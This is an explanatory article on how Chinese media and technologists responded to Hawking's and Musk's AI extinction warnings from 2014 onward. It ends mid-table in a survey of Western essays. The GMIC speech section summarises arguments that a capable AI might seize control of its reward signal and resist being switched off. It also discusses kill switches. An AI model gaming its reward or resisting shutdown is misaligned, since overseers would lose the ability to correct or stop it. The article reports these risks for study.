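# How China received Hawking's and Musk's warnings about AI: the Chinese debate on existential risk since 2016

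## What did Hawking and Musk warn of, and what had China heard before 2017?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose the chance of a decent future. A few researchers had worried about this for decades. The worry reached a mass audience in 2014, when the British physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began to speak about it in public. Chinese media carried Hawking's warning within a day. The Chinese debate has its own label, 人工智能威胁论 ("AI threat theory"), which some writers use for the claim that AI endangers humanity and others only for the claim that it endangers jobs.

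In the early years, most Chinese computer scientists who discussed the theory publicly dismissed it. Sheehan (2024) recounts in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that from about 2020 some of the country's most prominent computer scientists began to talk about catastrophic risk, and in October 2023 Xi Jinping, the head of the Communist Party, introduced an initiative that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Like Hawking's and Musk's warnings, that call stems from a fear of loss of control (失控), a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

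### The warnings and the argument behind them

Hawking made his best-known remark about AI in December 2014, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The BBC had asked him about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI to learn how he thought and suggest his next word. Hawking found such primitive AI very useful, but he worried about a machine that could match or surpass people: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

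Musk had spoken some weeks earlier, in October 2014, when he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He compared AI to the demon in horror stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water feels sure he can control what he has summoned, but is wrong. In the same remarks, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published, Musk leaned towards regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. He had also recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on Twitter that year, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a comment quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

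Neither man invented the argument. Hawking had put part of it into a newspaper article in May 2014, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Bostrom's book came out that July. Put together, it goes like this:

1. No law of physics ties intelligence to brains. Matter can take forms that compute better than a human brain does.
2. Designing machines is itself a job for intelligence. A machine that does the job better than people can improve its own design, and the improved machine can do it again.
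3. People have no such shortcut. Biological evolution is slow, so the machine leaves them behind.
4. The outcome is a superintelligence (超级智能), an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. It pursues whatever aims it has, and where these conflict with ours, ours give way.

Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduces the passage of the newspaper article that contains the claims about physics and self-improvement. The passage credits the mathematician Irving Good with the idea, in 1965, of machines that repeatedly improve their own design, and notes that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the resulting explosion the "singularity". Bostrom illustrated the last step with an analogy, which the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. That can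 go badly for gorillas even if nobody hates them.

Hawking and Bostrom differ a little on why a machine's aims might conflict with ours. In a speech of October 2016, which the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* gives in full, Hawking suggested that AI might develop a will of its own. Bostrom argues that most goals, once written in code, have consequences that nobody foresaw or wanted, so a machine that does exactly what it was programmed to do could still be a disaster. A critic who replies that machines have no consciousness and therefore no will answers Hawking's wording but not Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the machine to have a will.

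Other specialists were calmer, though their doubts were often more about timing than about the reasoning behind the warnings. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cited a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs this century, but it described the timing as very hard to predict.

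On 12 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation with both Hawking and Musk on its advisory board, published an open letter on AI. More than 150 people had signed it at the outset, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The letter is short and mild. It lists benefits AI could bring, including the end of disease and poverty, and calls for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want them to do. A longer document divides that research into problems, the last of which is control, or whether people can still fix a system they have built wrong. Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between those who feared superintelligence and those who, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought the press was giving their field a bad name. A signature therefore does not show that the signer expected a catastrophe.

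### Where the Chinese debate takes place

Party-state media, which the Communist Party or the government runs, set the official tone. They include the news agency Xinhua, the newspapers People's Daily and China Daily, and the broadcaster CGTN. Commercial news portals and technology sites depend on attracting readers, and they will print a scientist's answers at length. On the messaging app WeChat, organisations and individuals run public accounts, which publish articles that subscribers pass on to friends and colleagues. Zhihu, a large question-and-answer website, attracts students and technology workers and lets them post long arguments.

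All of these work under censorship. The authorities tell editors what to take down, platforms delete users' posts to stay out of trouble, and writers who know this leave things out beforehand. In March 2016, a commercial portal told readers to behave in a civilised way, spread no rumours and log in, even in the comment box under an article on a board game.

Warnings that machines may end the human race could probably circulate so freely in China because they contained no criticism of Chinese officials. Hawking's speech of October 2016 fits this explanation slightly less well, because he also warned of "new ways for the few to oppress the many". *霍金剑桥最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest Cambridge speech"; IT阅读排行榜, 2018) is a copy of a WeChat public account's post that carried the whole speech, including that sentence, in Chinese and English within eleven days. But this is one sentence on one account,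 and it does not mention China. A Chinese author who applied it to the Party would have been in a different position, and nobody can count how many thought of doing so and decided against it.

### What arrived in 2014 and 2015

The day after the BBC published Hawking's remark, China Daily's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) presented it sentence by sentence in Chinese and English, on a page for English learners. The next day, the paper ran an agency report, *Artificial intelligence 'could end human race'* (2014), among its top news. Neither piece played the warning down. The bilingual one gave Hawking's full argument, that AI could redesign itself while humans are limited by slow evolution, and included the view of a more optimistic expert.

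The translation made one mistake, rendering Hawking's "full artificial intelligence" as 人工智能的全盛时代, roughly "the heyday of AI", which suggests a period when AI is widespread. Hawking meant a different kind of machine. Chinese has terms for the distinction. Weak AI (弱人工智能) does set tasks, while strong AI (强人工智能) has general ability at the human level, and some authors' definitions also include consciousness.

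The American blogger Tim Urban made a much longer version of the argument in his essay *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), which appeared on 22 January. He asked readers to imagine an AI with the wits of a village idiot and the goal of making itself cleverer. He ended by comparing the arrival of a superintelligence to that of an all-powerful god, and asked whether the god would be kind. By February a Chinese translation was spreading on WeChat under a title presenting it as the strongest case yet that AI was reaching the singularity. This account comes from a hostile source, William Wang (王威廉, 2015), whose article *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") appeared in the June issue of the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the country's society of computer scientists. Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that the essay had startled ordinary readers and that many were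 asking whether humanity could now only wait to die.

Wang's full title asks whether singularity theory is science or junk science, and the article concludes that it is junk science. Wang uses the US National Academy of Sciences' definition, under which a scientific theory explains something in nature by bringing together facts, laws and tested hypotheses. Singularity theory, Wang argues, has no mathematics, measurable quantities or repeatable experiments. Wang then turns to Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose forecast of a singularity in 2045 Urban had drawn on. A search of the main international AI society's papers found none by Kurzweil. Wang also points out that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity supplements.

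Wang saw "absolutely no need" to worry about AI as it stood. Speech recognition failed with children, old people and strong accents. Translation from Chinese or Arabic into English was poor, and deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, had produced no breakthrough in reasoning, logic or planning. Wang closed by repeating another researcher's joke that people shouldn't be afraid of robots because their batteries would be flat in twenty minutes.

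Wang's response was a sensible answer to panic, and much of what it said about the systems of 2015 was fair. It was weaker as a reply to the argument. Whether Kurzweil sells vitamins has no bearing on whether a machine could improve its own design. The list of failures describes the technology of 2015, while Hawking and Bostrom were talking about a machine that did not exist yet. Wang does not mention Hawking, Bostrom, Musk or the open letter published five months earlier. Chinese computer scientists who knew the debate only from this exchange would have encountered the danger only through a blogger's version of Kurzweil's ideas.

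On 29 March 2015, Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, interviewed Musk and Bill Gates on stage at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual meeting of politicians and businesspeople on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is hard. He said people should therefore put far more effort into making AI safe than into advancing it.

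Gates agreed and recommended Bostrom's book. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) records his own version of the argument. He said that evolution has given us a general algorithm for turning experience into knowledge, but that it runs on the brain, a very slow computer that has little memory and can send data to other brains only by talking. If the same algorithm ran on silicon, he argued, it would be superhuman almost at once.

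The Chinese press did not report all of this accurately. China Daily's own report, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), keeps the comparison with nuclear energy and the possibility of disaster, but reduces Musk's demand that safety come well ahead of progress to advice not to rush. Liu also turns Gates's point about silicon into a remark about "mathematical models of the evolution of man" and attributes it to Musk. In a smaller slip, Liu has Musk say first "safety" and then that "security is required and necessary", where Musk had said "safety".

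The reporter was most likely translating back from Chinese, which has one word, anquan (安全), for both safety and security. Safety here means that a system causes no accidents, and security means that nobody attacks or subverts it. The same confusion arises with official statements and rules. As Sheehan points out, senior Party leaders have for years called for AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable, and the context suggests that they had national security and sovereign control in mind. China's first rules on algorithms called for anquan evaluations from companies, largely to stop politically sensitive content. An official who calls for AI anquan may be thinking of a runaway machine, a foreign hacker or a forbidden post, and often only the context shows which.

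### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Go is an old and prestigious game in China, and many players had expected machines to take years longer to master it.

Baidu's search records show how the match affected public interest in AI. A research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing used them in *人工智能驱动的中国经济数字化转型* (2018) ("China's AI-driven digital economic transformation") to track searches from January 2014 to June 2017. Searches for basic terms such as "artificial intelligence" stayed level until February 2016, apart from one clear but brief spike in May 2014, when Microsoft opened its chatbot Xiaoice for public testing. They rose sharply in March 2016 and kept rising. Searches for more specialised terms such as "deep learning" peaked that month, then fell back, but stayed above their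 level before the match.

Hawking's interview, Urban's essay and the Boao session all fall within the period when search counts were flat. These counts are a rough measure here, since they show interest in AI of any kind and people who had read Urban on WeChat had no need to look him up on Baidu. Still, the counts show a lasting change after a game of Go but not after Hawking's warning.

The match also revived the threat theory. On the day of the first game, the commercial portal Phoenix published interviews with Wang and with Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University. Both had expected AlphaGo to win one game at most, and both rejected the idea of a threat (Zhu Shiqi 朱诗琦, 2016). Zhou said that AI was a tool, and that an aeroplane would never have chicks with a real bird. He also argued that AI, as a science, has known limits, because researchers can tell what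 a system will be able to do from the techniques that go into it. The match counted against this last argument. Zhou had judged from DeepMind's published techniques that AlphaGo was not as good as the best human players, though he allowed that Google, DeepMind's owner, might be hiding something. Within a week, AlphaGo had beaten one of those players four times. A popular reader comment under the interviews said that beating the machine was easy because people could just pull the plug.

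Other voices were less dismissive. In *人机对战再掀人工智能热议* ("Man-machine match stirs up the AI debate again"), a news item in a Chinese science journal, Zhu Yehua (祝叶华, 2016) found both supporters and opponents of the threat theory. One supporter, He Wanqing, a council member of the China Computer Federation, saw the danger in people's own cooperation and failure to act rather than in machines that surpass them in everything. Zhu correctly explained Hawking's point that a very capable AI whose goals differ from ours would do harm without malice, but named American military drones as the main target of the 2015 open letter, which suggests confusion with a separate letter on autonomous weapons from later that year. An opinion piece in the party-state press, China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016), called fears of enslavement unnecessary, "at least for the time being".

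Nine days after the last game, a televised debate at Boao put the question to six panellists, three of them from Chinese technology companies. According to the Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), four expected AI to surpass human intelligence before 2045, and four thought that machines might become conscious. The heads of the search company Sogou and of Microsoft's research arm in Asia disagreed, arguing that people set a machine's objectives and that it has no creativity or self-awareness of its own. All six said that humans should not regard AI as a competitor, and some expected it to help keep order in human society and protect people from disasters. Most of the panel therefore expected superhuman machines, an idea Wang had called junk science nine months earlier, but did not draw Hawking's conclusion.

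At the turn of the year, an improved AlphaGo won sixty games in a row online against the best Chinese, Japanese and Korean players. Writing in a Xinhua newspaper that January, Fu (付), Wang (王) and colleagues (2017) asked what this meant for China's own AI. They were hopeful, citing a government plan that foresaw a market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018 and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who saw Chinese advantages in talent, market size and local knowledge. Their article presented AlphaGo as a problem because a foreign company had built it. Media scholars call this framing, which means stressing some aspects of an issue over others and so promoting a particular view of the problem, its cause and its remedy.

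## How was Hawking's 2017 speech in Beijing received?

Until 2017, Hawking's warnings about AI reached China mostly as translations of what he had told other audiences. That April he addressed one to a Chinese audience, in a video speech for the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing. *Day one of GMIC* (Shao, 2017) gives the technology fair's expected attendance as 40,000, with 500 exhibitors. The organisers' chairman and chief executive had flown to England in early April to talk to Hawking, according to *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017) ("Professor Hawking's speech at GMIC Beijing 2017"). He then recorded the speech and answered eight questions from China. The organisers opened the conference with the speech on 27 April.

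### What Hawking told the conference

The science outlet *The Intellectual* (知识分子) published the whole speech in English and Chinese a week later, taking the text from the organisers' WeChat account. Hawking began by saying that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory match and then exceed human intelligence. He said AI might help people without limit, push them aside or "conceivably" destroy them.

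He divided the concerns into short-term and long-term ones. In the short term, a self-driving car might have to weigh a small risk of a serious crash against a much larger risk of a minor one. Governments would have to decide whether to ban autonomous weapons and, if they didn't, who would be to blame for a malfunction. AI was also getting better at interpreting large sets of surveillance data, and it would displace workers. In the long term, he was concerned that humans would lose control of AI, because superintelligences might arise that did not act as humans wished and would threaten humanity.

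Much of this came almost word for word from the longer document behind the open letter of 2015, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Hawking told the conference that existing tools, "such as reinforcement learning, and simple utility functions", could not solve the control problem. He didn't explain why, but Russell and colleagues do:

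- In reinforcement learning, a system learns by receiving rewards for good results. Once it is capable enough, it may try to seize control of the reward signal itself instead of doing the work that the reward stood for.
- A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes, so that a machine can pick the best one. People would have to write everything they care about into it. They can't yet do this even for a body of law, and a literal version would work badly, because lawmakers rely on people to apply the law flexibly.
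- Whatever its task, a system that chooses the best way to complete it has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish.

The audience heard the conclusion without these reasons, but it did hear Hawking repeat that AI could develop "a will of its own".

Hawking then repeated that full AI could end the human race, giving the use of powerful autonomous weapons as his example. He moved from AI to nuclear weapons, about 14,000 of them in nine countries, and to the famine that a nuclear winter would cause. He apologised for possibly having frightened everyone "with talk of doom", reminded his listeners that they could influence what the industry built, and called for support for international treaties and for letters to governments.

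The Beijing speech left out one warning from Hawking's Cambridge speech of October 2016, that AI could help the few to oppress the many. It repeated the warnings next to it, about autonomous weapons, disruption to the economy and a machine with its own will. Hawking may have cut the line himself, out of tact or to save time, or the organisers may have asked him to, though the remark about surveillance data stayed in.

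### What the Chinese text changed

The published Chinese is mostly faithful, but it departs from the English at several points that bear on the warning.

| Hawking's English | Published Chinese | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| "conceivably destroyed by it" | 很可能被它毁灭 | very likely destroyed by it |
| "Are such days topic outcomes possible" | 如今这样的话题是否会成为现实 | will topics like these nowadays become reality |
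| "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" | 也许科学研究应该暂停片刻 | perhaps scientific research should pause for a moment |
| "the development of full AI" | 人工智能的全方位发展 | the all-round development of AI |
| A kill switch "didn't help the scientists on board the spaceship" | 哈尔没有让科学家们进入太空舱 | Hal did not let the scientists into the space capsule |

The first change made the warning stronger. Hawking had said that nobody could know what AI would do to us, and that it could "conceivably" destroy us. In Chinese he seems to say both that we cannot know and that destruction is very likely. The translator was probably careless rather than alarmist, because the translation also uses 很可能 ("very likely") for "likely" and "potentially" elsewhere in the speech. Still, the change made the warning easier to rebut, since showing that a catastrophe is improbable answers "very likely" but not "conceivably".

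The transcriber misheard "dystopic" as "days topic". Russell and colleagues quote the same question from a Stanford study with the correct word. The translator tried to make sense of the garbled English and wrote a phrase about today's topics, which made a direct question about whether such a catastrophe is possible vague. The error did little damage because the sentence before it, on loss of control and the threat to humanity, was translated correctly.

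The next two changes in the translation could make Hawking seem opposed to progress in AI. He had asked researchers to work "not only" on making AI more capable but also on its benefit to society. In the Chinese version, he wants research to pause and then shift from capability to social benefit. "Full AI", meaning a machine with general human-level ability, became AI that develops in all directions. China Daily had also changed the term's meaning in 2014, translating it as "the heyday of AI". In July 2017 Zhu Yehua, who had covered the AlphaGo debate for the same science journal, placed Hawking and Musk "firmly" on the side opposed to AI's development. This translation may not be the reason, since Zhu cited other statements by both men. The Chinese text also kept Hawking's remark that he was an optimist at heart.

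The translation lost the point of Hawking's sentence about Hal, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hawking had just described a report to the European Parliament that called for a kill switch in every robot, and joked that this had been no help to Hal's crew. Instead of translating the joke, the translator seems to have written down what they remembered of the film, in which Hal locks an astronaut out. The joke was the only place where the speech touched on the popular reply to warnings about AI, that people can always switch the machine off.

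### Eight questions, none about superintelligence

The host read out questions from Chinese entrepreneurs, scientists and internet users. The first came from the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote that large internet companies could make huge progress in AI by violating their users' privacy, and that start-ups without such data could not keep up. Lee said that Hawking had often talked of restraining AI but that restraining people was much harder, and asked what could be done about these companies. Hawking answered that, as he understood it, they used the data only for statistics, and that any use of personal information should be banned. He added that quantum cryptography could protect everything on the internet, though the security services would object. He meant intelligence agencies, but the Chinese version has 安全服务, which reads more like a service sold by a computer security firm and so weakened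 his remark about state surveillance.

Fu Sheng, head of the app company Cheetah Mobile, asked whether the soul might be a form of quantum existence. Hawking called the soul a Christian idea tied to an afterlife, which he considered a fairy story. He also said there was no essential difference between a brain and a computer, citing computers' victories at chess and Go. This exchange came closest to the argument behind his warning, because someone who thinks a mind needs more than computation can reject the first step of that argument.

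The other questions ranged more widely. Ya-Qin Zhang, then president of Baidu and years later a signatory of warnings about AI, asked what would follow data-driven computation and AI as a way of understanding the universe, and Hawking replied that physics needed a quantum theory that includes gravity. Shoucheng Zhang, a physicist at Stanford, asked what to write to aliens about humanity's greatest achievements. Hawking chose Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's Last Theorem, since aliens would not understand our art. The host asked for three books that technology leaders should read, and Hawking replied that they should be writing books instead. A user of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site similar to Twitter, asked for advice on life. Another asked what would drive the next great change after stone, steam and electricity. Hawking named computer science, including AI and quantum computing,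 and added without prompting that "we must make sure we control AI".

The singer and investor Hu Haiquan asked the only question about extinction. He wanted to know whether, apart from asteroids and similar threats, any insoluble problem could wipe out humanity before it learned to settle other planets. Hawking listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, all of which he thought people could solve. He did not mention AI, perhaps because he felt he had covered it in the speech, where he had said that its creation could be the last event in the history of civilisation.

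The questions are weak evidence of how people reacted to the speech, since Hawking recorded his answers and the questioners had probably written to him before they heard it. They do show what prominent people in Chinese technology wanted to ask a man famous partly for warning about AI. Two of the questioners had discussed AI on a panel a month earlier, at the Boao Forum in March 2017. The summary in the Boao Forum for Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists as a key point that AI replaces people only in science-fiction films and that this is "impossible in reality in today's world", without identifying which panellists held this view.

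### Kai-Fu Lee's answer from the stage

Lee spoke later that morning about scientists who start companies. Reports of his reply to Hawking vary. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) says he accepted that AI may one day destroy humans but thought this was still far away. The South China Morning Post, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports him as saying that we cannot conclude from today's science that AI will overcome humans at all levels. The transcript on the website of his own firm, Sinovation Ventures (创新工场), is the most cautious. In it, Lee calls the future Hawking described real, and says it is unknown whether AI will have consciousness, evolve by itself or come to control humans, but that we do know we can bring out applications.

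Hawking had also said that we cannot know, but he saw this as a reason to do research on control now, whereas Lee saw it as a reason to work with what is known.

CGTN listed four issues that Lee wanted people to look at first:

1. AI will create enormous wealth, which could lift people out of poverty.
2. Companies with superior AI and data may misuse them.
3. If AI takes half of all jobs, what will those people do in ten to fifteen years?
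4. What should AI developers do with their skills?

The first and last items on Lee's list are opportunities more than dangers. CGTN introduced the list as a way to make sure that AI "does not get out of control", but someone could settle all four and be no closer to controlling a superintelligence, the problem Hawking had raised. Lee's concerns were still serious, and two months later he made a similar case to American readers in the New York Times.

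Lee spoke on a panel that morning with Ya-Qin Zhang and Hongjiang Zhang, head of the software company Kingsoft. The transcript, 活动家's *GMIC2017大会嘉宾演讲* (2017) ("Guest speeches at GMIC 2017"), is mostly about business. When the moderator asked him to picture the world in nineteen years, Lee said that his firm looked about ten years ahead and that anything beyond that was for Professor Hawking and other scholars to work out. Hongjiang Zhang predicted that AI would help people, replace them and surpass them, then went straight on to how scientists should find uses for it.

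Near the end, the moderator brought up Hawking's view that technology causes trouble when it develops faster than people and society. She then asked how individuals could improve themselves to keep up. Lee replied with a list of work that machines would leave to humans. He put the best AI scientists at the top and said they would also have to make sure that AI could not get out of control (失控). He thus raised the need for control as part of his career advice.

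### On the exhibition floor

The journalist Linda Lew asked staff from six AI and robotics companies at the fair about Hawking's message, for the technology site TechNode (2017). Nobody she quotes called the danger nonsense. Most put it a long way off:

- Kong Lingtao of Smart Dynamics, which makes reception robots, said that AI replacing humans was still theory, and that whether it could threaten them would be clear in thirty or fifty years.
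- Yang Liang of Emotibot, whose firm hoped to build a self-evolving AI with feelings, expected AI to be good for humanity for the next few decades. Hawking must be looking beyond that, Yang thought, and then "it'll be really hard to tell".
- Kyle Pang of Slightech pointed out that humans can deceive robots, while robots would need a very long time to learn to deceive humans. People should use that time to prevent an uprising as far as they could.
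- Zhou Yue of the speech-recognition company iFlytek thought AI was more of a good thing, because machines could not replace humour or a taste for art, and the arts might flourish.
- Reymo Hong of the robot maker Ubtech half agreed with Hawking. The harm Hong had in mind was accidents in medicine, which could set back the development of AI.

Xiao Xuesong, who sold navigation systems for BooCax, told Lew that if AI began to evolve by itself, it would be like the movies. When Lew asked whether that meant an apocalypse, Xiao replied, "Um. Hopefully not."

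Several of these people worked in sales, and Lew questioned them without warning, next to the products they had come to sell, so their answers are weak evidence of what Chinese engineers believed. But the reply from Pang, a sales manager, is close to the argument for starting research on AI control early.

### The press

The English-language party-state media reported the warning prominently. Shao wrote in her first-day report for CGTN that Hawking's fear might sound like Hollywood now but could soon become reality, then moved on to robots and virtual reality. CGTN's longer article the next day quoted him on machines that redesign themselves and followed this with Lee's response. The article also gave its own reason for calm, which was that AI was still in its weak phase, so people did not yet think about the threats.

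Ma (2017), in the China Daily article *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI*, went furthest in emphasizing the danger. The article opens with the story of Hal's attack on the crew and later calls loss of control over superintelligences the "ultimate concern". Ma wrote that other participants echoed Hawking's views, but neither of the two he quotes was talking about loss of control. Lee spoke about lost jobs and privacy, and Ya-Qin Zhang had told students that machines were learning and that the students must learn faster.

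Meng's article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Stephen Hawking's question to China*, discussed the speech in the context of the country's race with Western companies. It noted that Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, had its own AI programme and that Lee's firm was betting heavily on AI. It closed with a forecast by the bank UBS that AI could be worth up to three trillion dollars a year to Asia by 2030 and put 50 million jobs there at risk. The newspaper quoted Hawking as saying that humans "could be" superseded, which is weaker than his actual words, "would be superseded".

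All three outlets wrote in English, largely for readers outside mainland China. Mainland readers could find the speech itself in Chinese, including in the games section of a commercial portal.

### The fame that carried the message

Hawking opened an account on Weibo on 12 April 2016, a year before the conference. It drew more than 1.3 million followers in eight hours, according to China Daily's *Stephen Hawking's Weibo attracts 1.3 million followers in 8 hours* (2016), which attributed his popularity to his work on the Big Bang and his perseverance despite his disability. *A Brief History of Time* had long been a bestseller in China. What's on Weibo reported that his team ran the account with a social media company and that he signed the messages that came from him personally. He wished students luck in the university entrance examination, and in November 2017 he answered a question from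 the pop star Wang Junkai about moving to other planets.

News of Hawking's death on 14 March 2018 drew nearly half a billion clicks in China, according to *'Uncle Hawking' draws nearly half-billion clicks from mourning Chinese* (2018). *Beloved physicist Hawking mourned* (Zhang, 2018) reported more than 50,000 new comments in five hours under his last Weibo post. He had between four and five million followers by then. The Foreign Ministry and People's Daily paid tribute to him, and the newspaper asked its 56.5 million Weibo followers to reflect on his words about science and life. Chinese pupils had for years written essays about him as the person who inspired them most, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, *Hawking's death triggers emotional goodbyes and tributes in China* (2018).

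AI had little place in the mourning for Hawking. The Reuters report does not mention it, and neither does CGTN's *Stephen Hawking*, an article about his life on Weibo. The South China Morning Post did recall the Beijing speech in *How Stephen Hawking reached cult status in China* and in *Stephen Hawking mourned by Chinese netizens*, which called its warning timely for a country that wanted to lead the world in AI. The mourners quoted in these reports remembered him as the man who had got them interested in physics.

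## How have Chinese media reported Musk's warnings and later ones from the West?

The best-known reply to Hawking's Beijing speech in April 2017 came from Kai-Fu Lee, who spoke later the same morning. Musk gave his next big warning on 15 July, when he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and urged them to regulate it early. Another American billionaire, Facebook's head Mark Zuckerberg, replied about a week later in a live video, calling people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" pretty irresponsible. The press reported the warning and the reply together. On 25 July Musk wrote on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

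### Musk against Zuckerberg

Xinhua's *Should we worry about AI?* (2017) opens with "The war between tech titans has begun" and presents supporters of both Musk and Zuckerberg. On Musk's side, it gives Hawking and Bill Gates a sentence or two each. On Zuckerberg's, it cites Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu, who saw no clear path to AI that surpasses people and wanted everyone to worry about jobs instead. It also cites Tuomas Sandholm, whose poker program had beaten top professionals that January, and who called the risks "way over-hyped". Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, told Xinhua that AI can make life better, but she also warned of bad uses and wanted everybody from students to lawmakers to discuss them. "AI" sounds like the Chinese word for love, and the article ends with her remark that the ultimate power is love, not AI.

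Xinhua's seemingly even-handed account favoured the optimists. Three of the four were AI scientists, and Xinhua had interviewed two of them itself. The worried side consisted of two businessmen and a physicist, and Xinhua printed their conclusions without their reasons. For example, it reported that Musk expected robots to do everything better than people, but not why that might end civilisation.

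CGTN's *Musk vs Zuckerberg*, published the same month, stated Musk's fear of extinction plainly, then turned to what it called more immediate challenges: lost jobs, biased chatbots, and who pays when a self-driving car kills someone. CGTN quoted Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists behind the warnings, only on his expectation that machines would understand language like a college student within a decade. On superintelligence, it quoted Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that worrying about it "would be a tragic waste of time" because machines could not think in ways nobody had programmed.

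The CGTN article ends with a separate section on China. It covers that month's national AI plan, including its targets for the size of the industry, then Baidu's self-driving platform, a Tencent scheme for start-ups and an experimental Alibaba shop with hardly any staff. This section presents self-driving technology as a sign of progress, although a few paragraphs earlier the article described it as a threat to the jobs of almost four million American drivers.

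The two-sided treatment appeared in Western media before Chinese editors used it. Phys.org ran the story as *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). In Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) described one man as optimistic and the other as pessimistic. CGTN credited Reuters and the Associated Press with some of its material but added its own ending.

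### Pride, hope and fear on CGTN

That ending was fairly typical of the broadcaster, to judge by a later study of its videos. On 11 March 2021 van Noort (2022), in *On the use of pride, hope and fear*, searched CGTN's YouTube channel for "Artificial Intelligence" from a public computer with a new email account, and took the first 50 results. They dated from 2016 to March 2021 and ranged from short clips to long talk shows. Van Noort looked for emotions in the pictures, captions and speech, and asked what each emotion did for the image of AI and of China. The pattern was clear after 30 videos, and the other 20 confirmed it:

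- **Hope** went with China's future. The videos presented the country as a late starter that was catching up with the United States.
- **Pride** went with its achievements, from bullet trains to smart bins. One video reported that 32% of Chinese businesses applied AI, against 22% in the United States and 18% in the European Union.
- **Fear** belonged largely to the Americans. One host asked whether the United States was "suddenly losing confidence in itself", and several videos rejected the idea that China was a threat. Where the videos dealt with fear of AI itself, the subject was mostly jobs and data privacy.

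In one video, a presenter used Hawking's line that AI would be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity as a prompt for studio guests. Another showed Musk debating Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in 2019. Ma told the audience not to worry about jobs, and Musk replied that AI would make jobs pointless, with writing AI software probably the last to go. In a third video, an entrepreneur mentioned people who believe that AI "will get out of control", then explained that people always expect a new technology to destroy all the jobs. No one remarked on the change of subject from loss of control to unemployment.

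The study is a close reading, so it does not report how many videos each emotion appears in. Which 50 videos came first also depended on YouTube's ranking. The audience is a bigger limit for the present question, because the videos show how a state broadcaster wanted foreigners to see Chinese AI. They are in English, on a site that the Chinese authorities block, and van Noort thinks they are aimed at viewers in Europe and America and perhaps Chinese professionals living abroad.

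Journalism for readers at home was often harsher. Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* collected 23 of the most influential investigative reports on AI that appeared on WeChat between 2019 and 2023, and found them sceptical or even hostile. One described delivery riders who risked their lives to meet deadlines an algorithm had set. After it spread, two large companies promised to change their apps. Other reports dealt with dating apps and with software that manages factory workers. The three main criticisms identified in the article all concern AI in daily life and work, not extinction. Chinese journalists could evidently attack AI and the companies selling it, so a ban on bad news about the technology cannot explain why warnings like Musk's got so little space.

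### Four Western essays and their Chinese readers

By the mid-2020s the warnings themselves had changed. Hawking and Musk had spoken of a distant or undated machine. The newer authors, several of whom had worked at leading AI companies, expected superintelligence within a few years and wrote about it at length. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied how mainland media handled four such texts during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The latest was *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, which appeared in January 2026. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, reports these figures for the coverage:

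| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles | Likely total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
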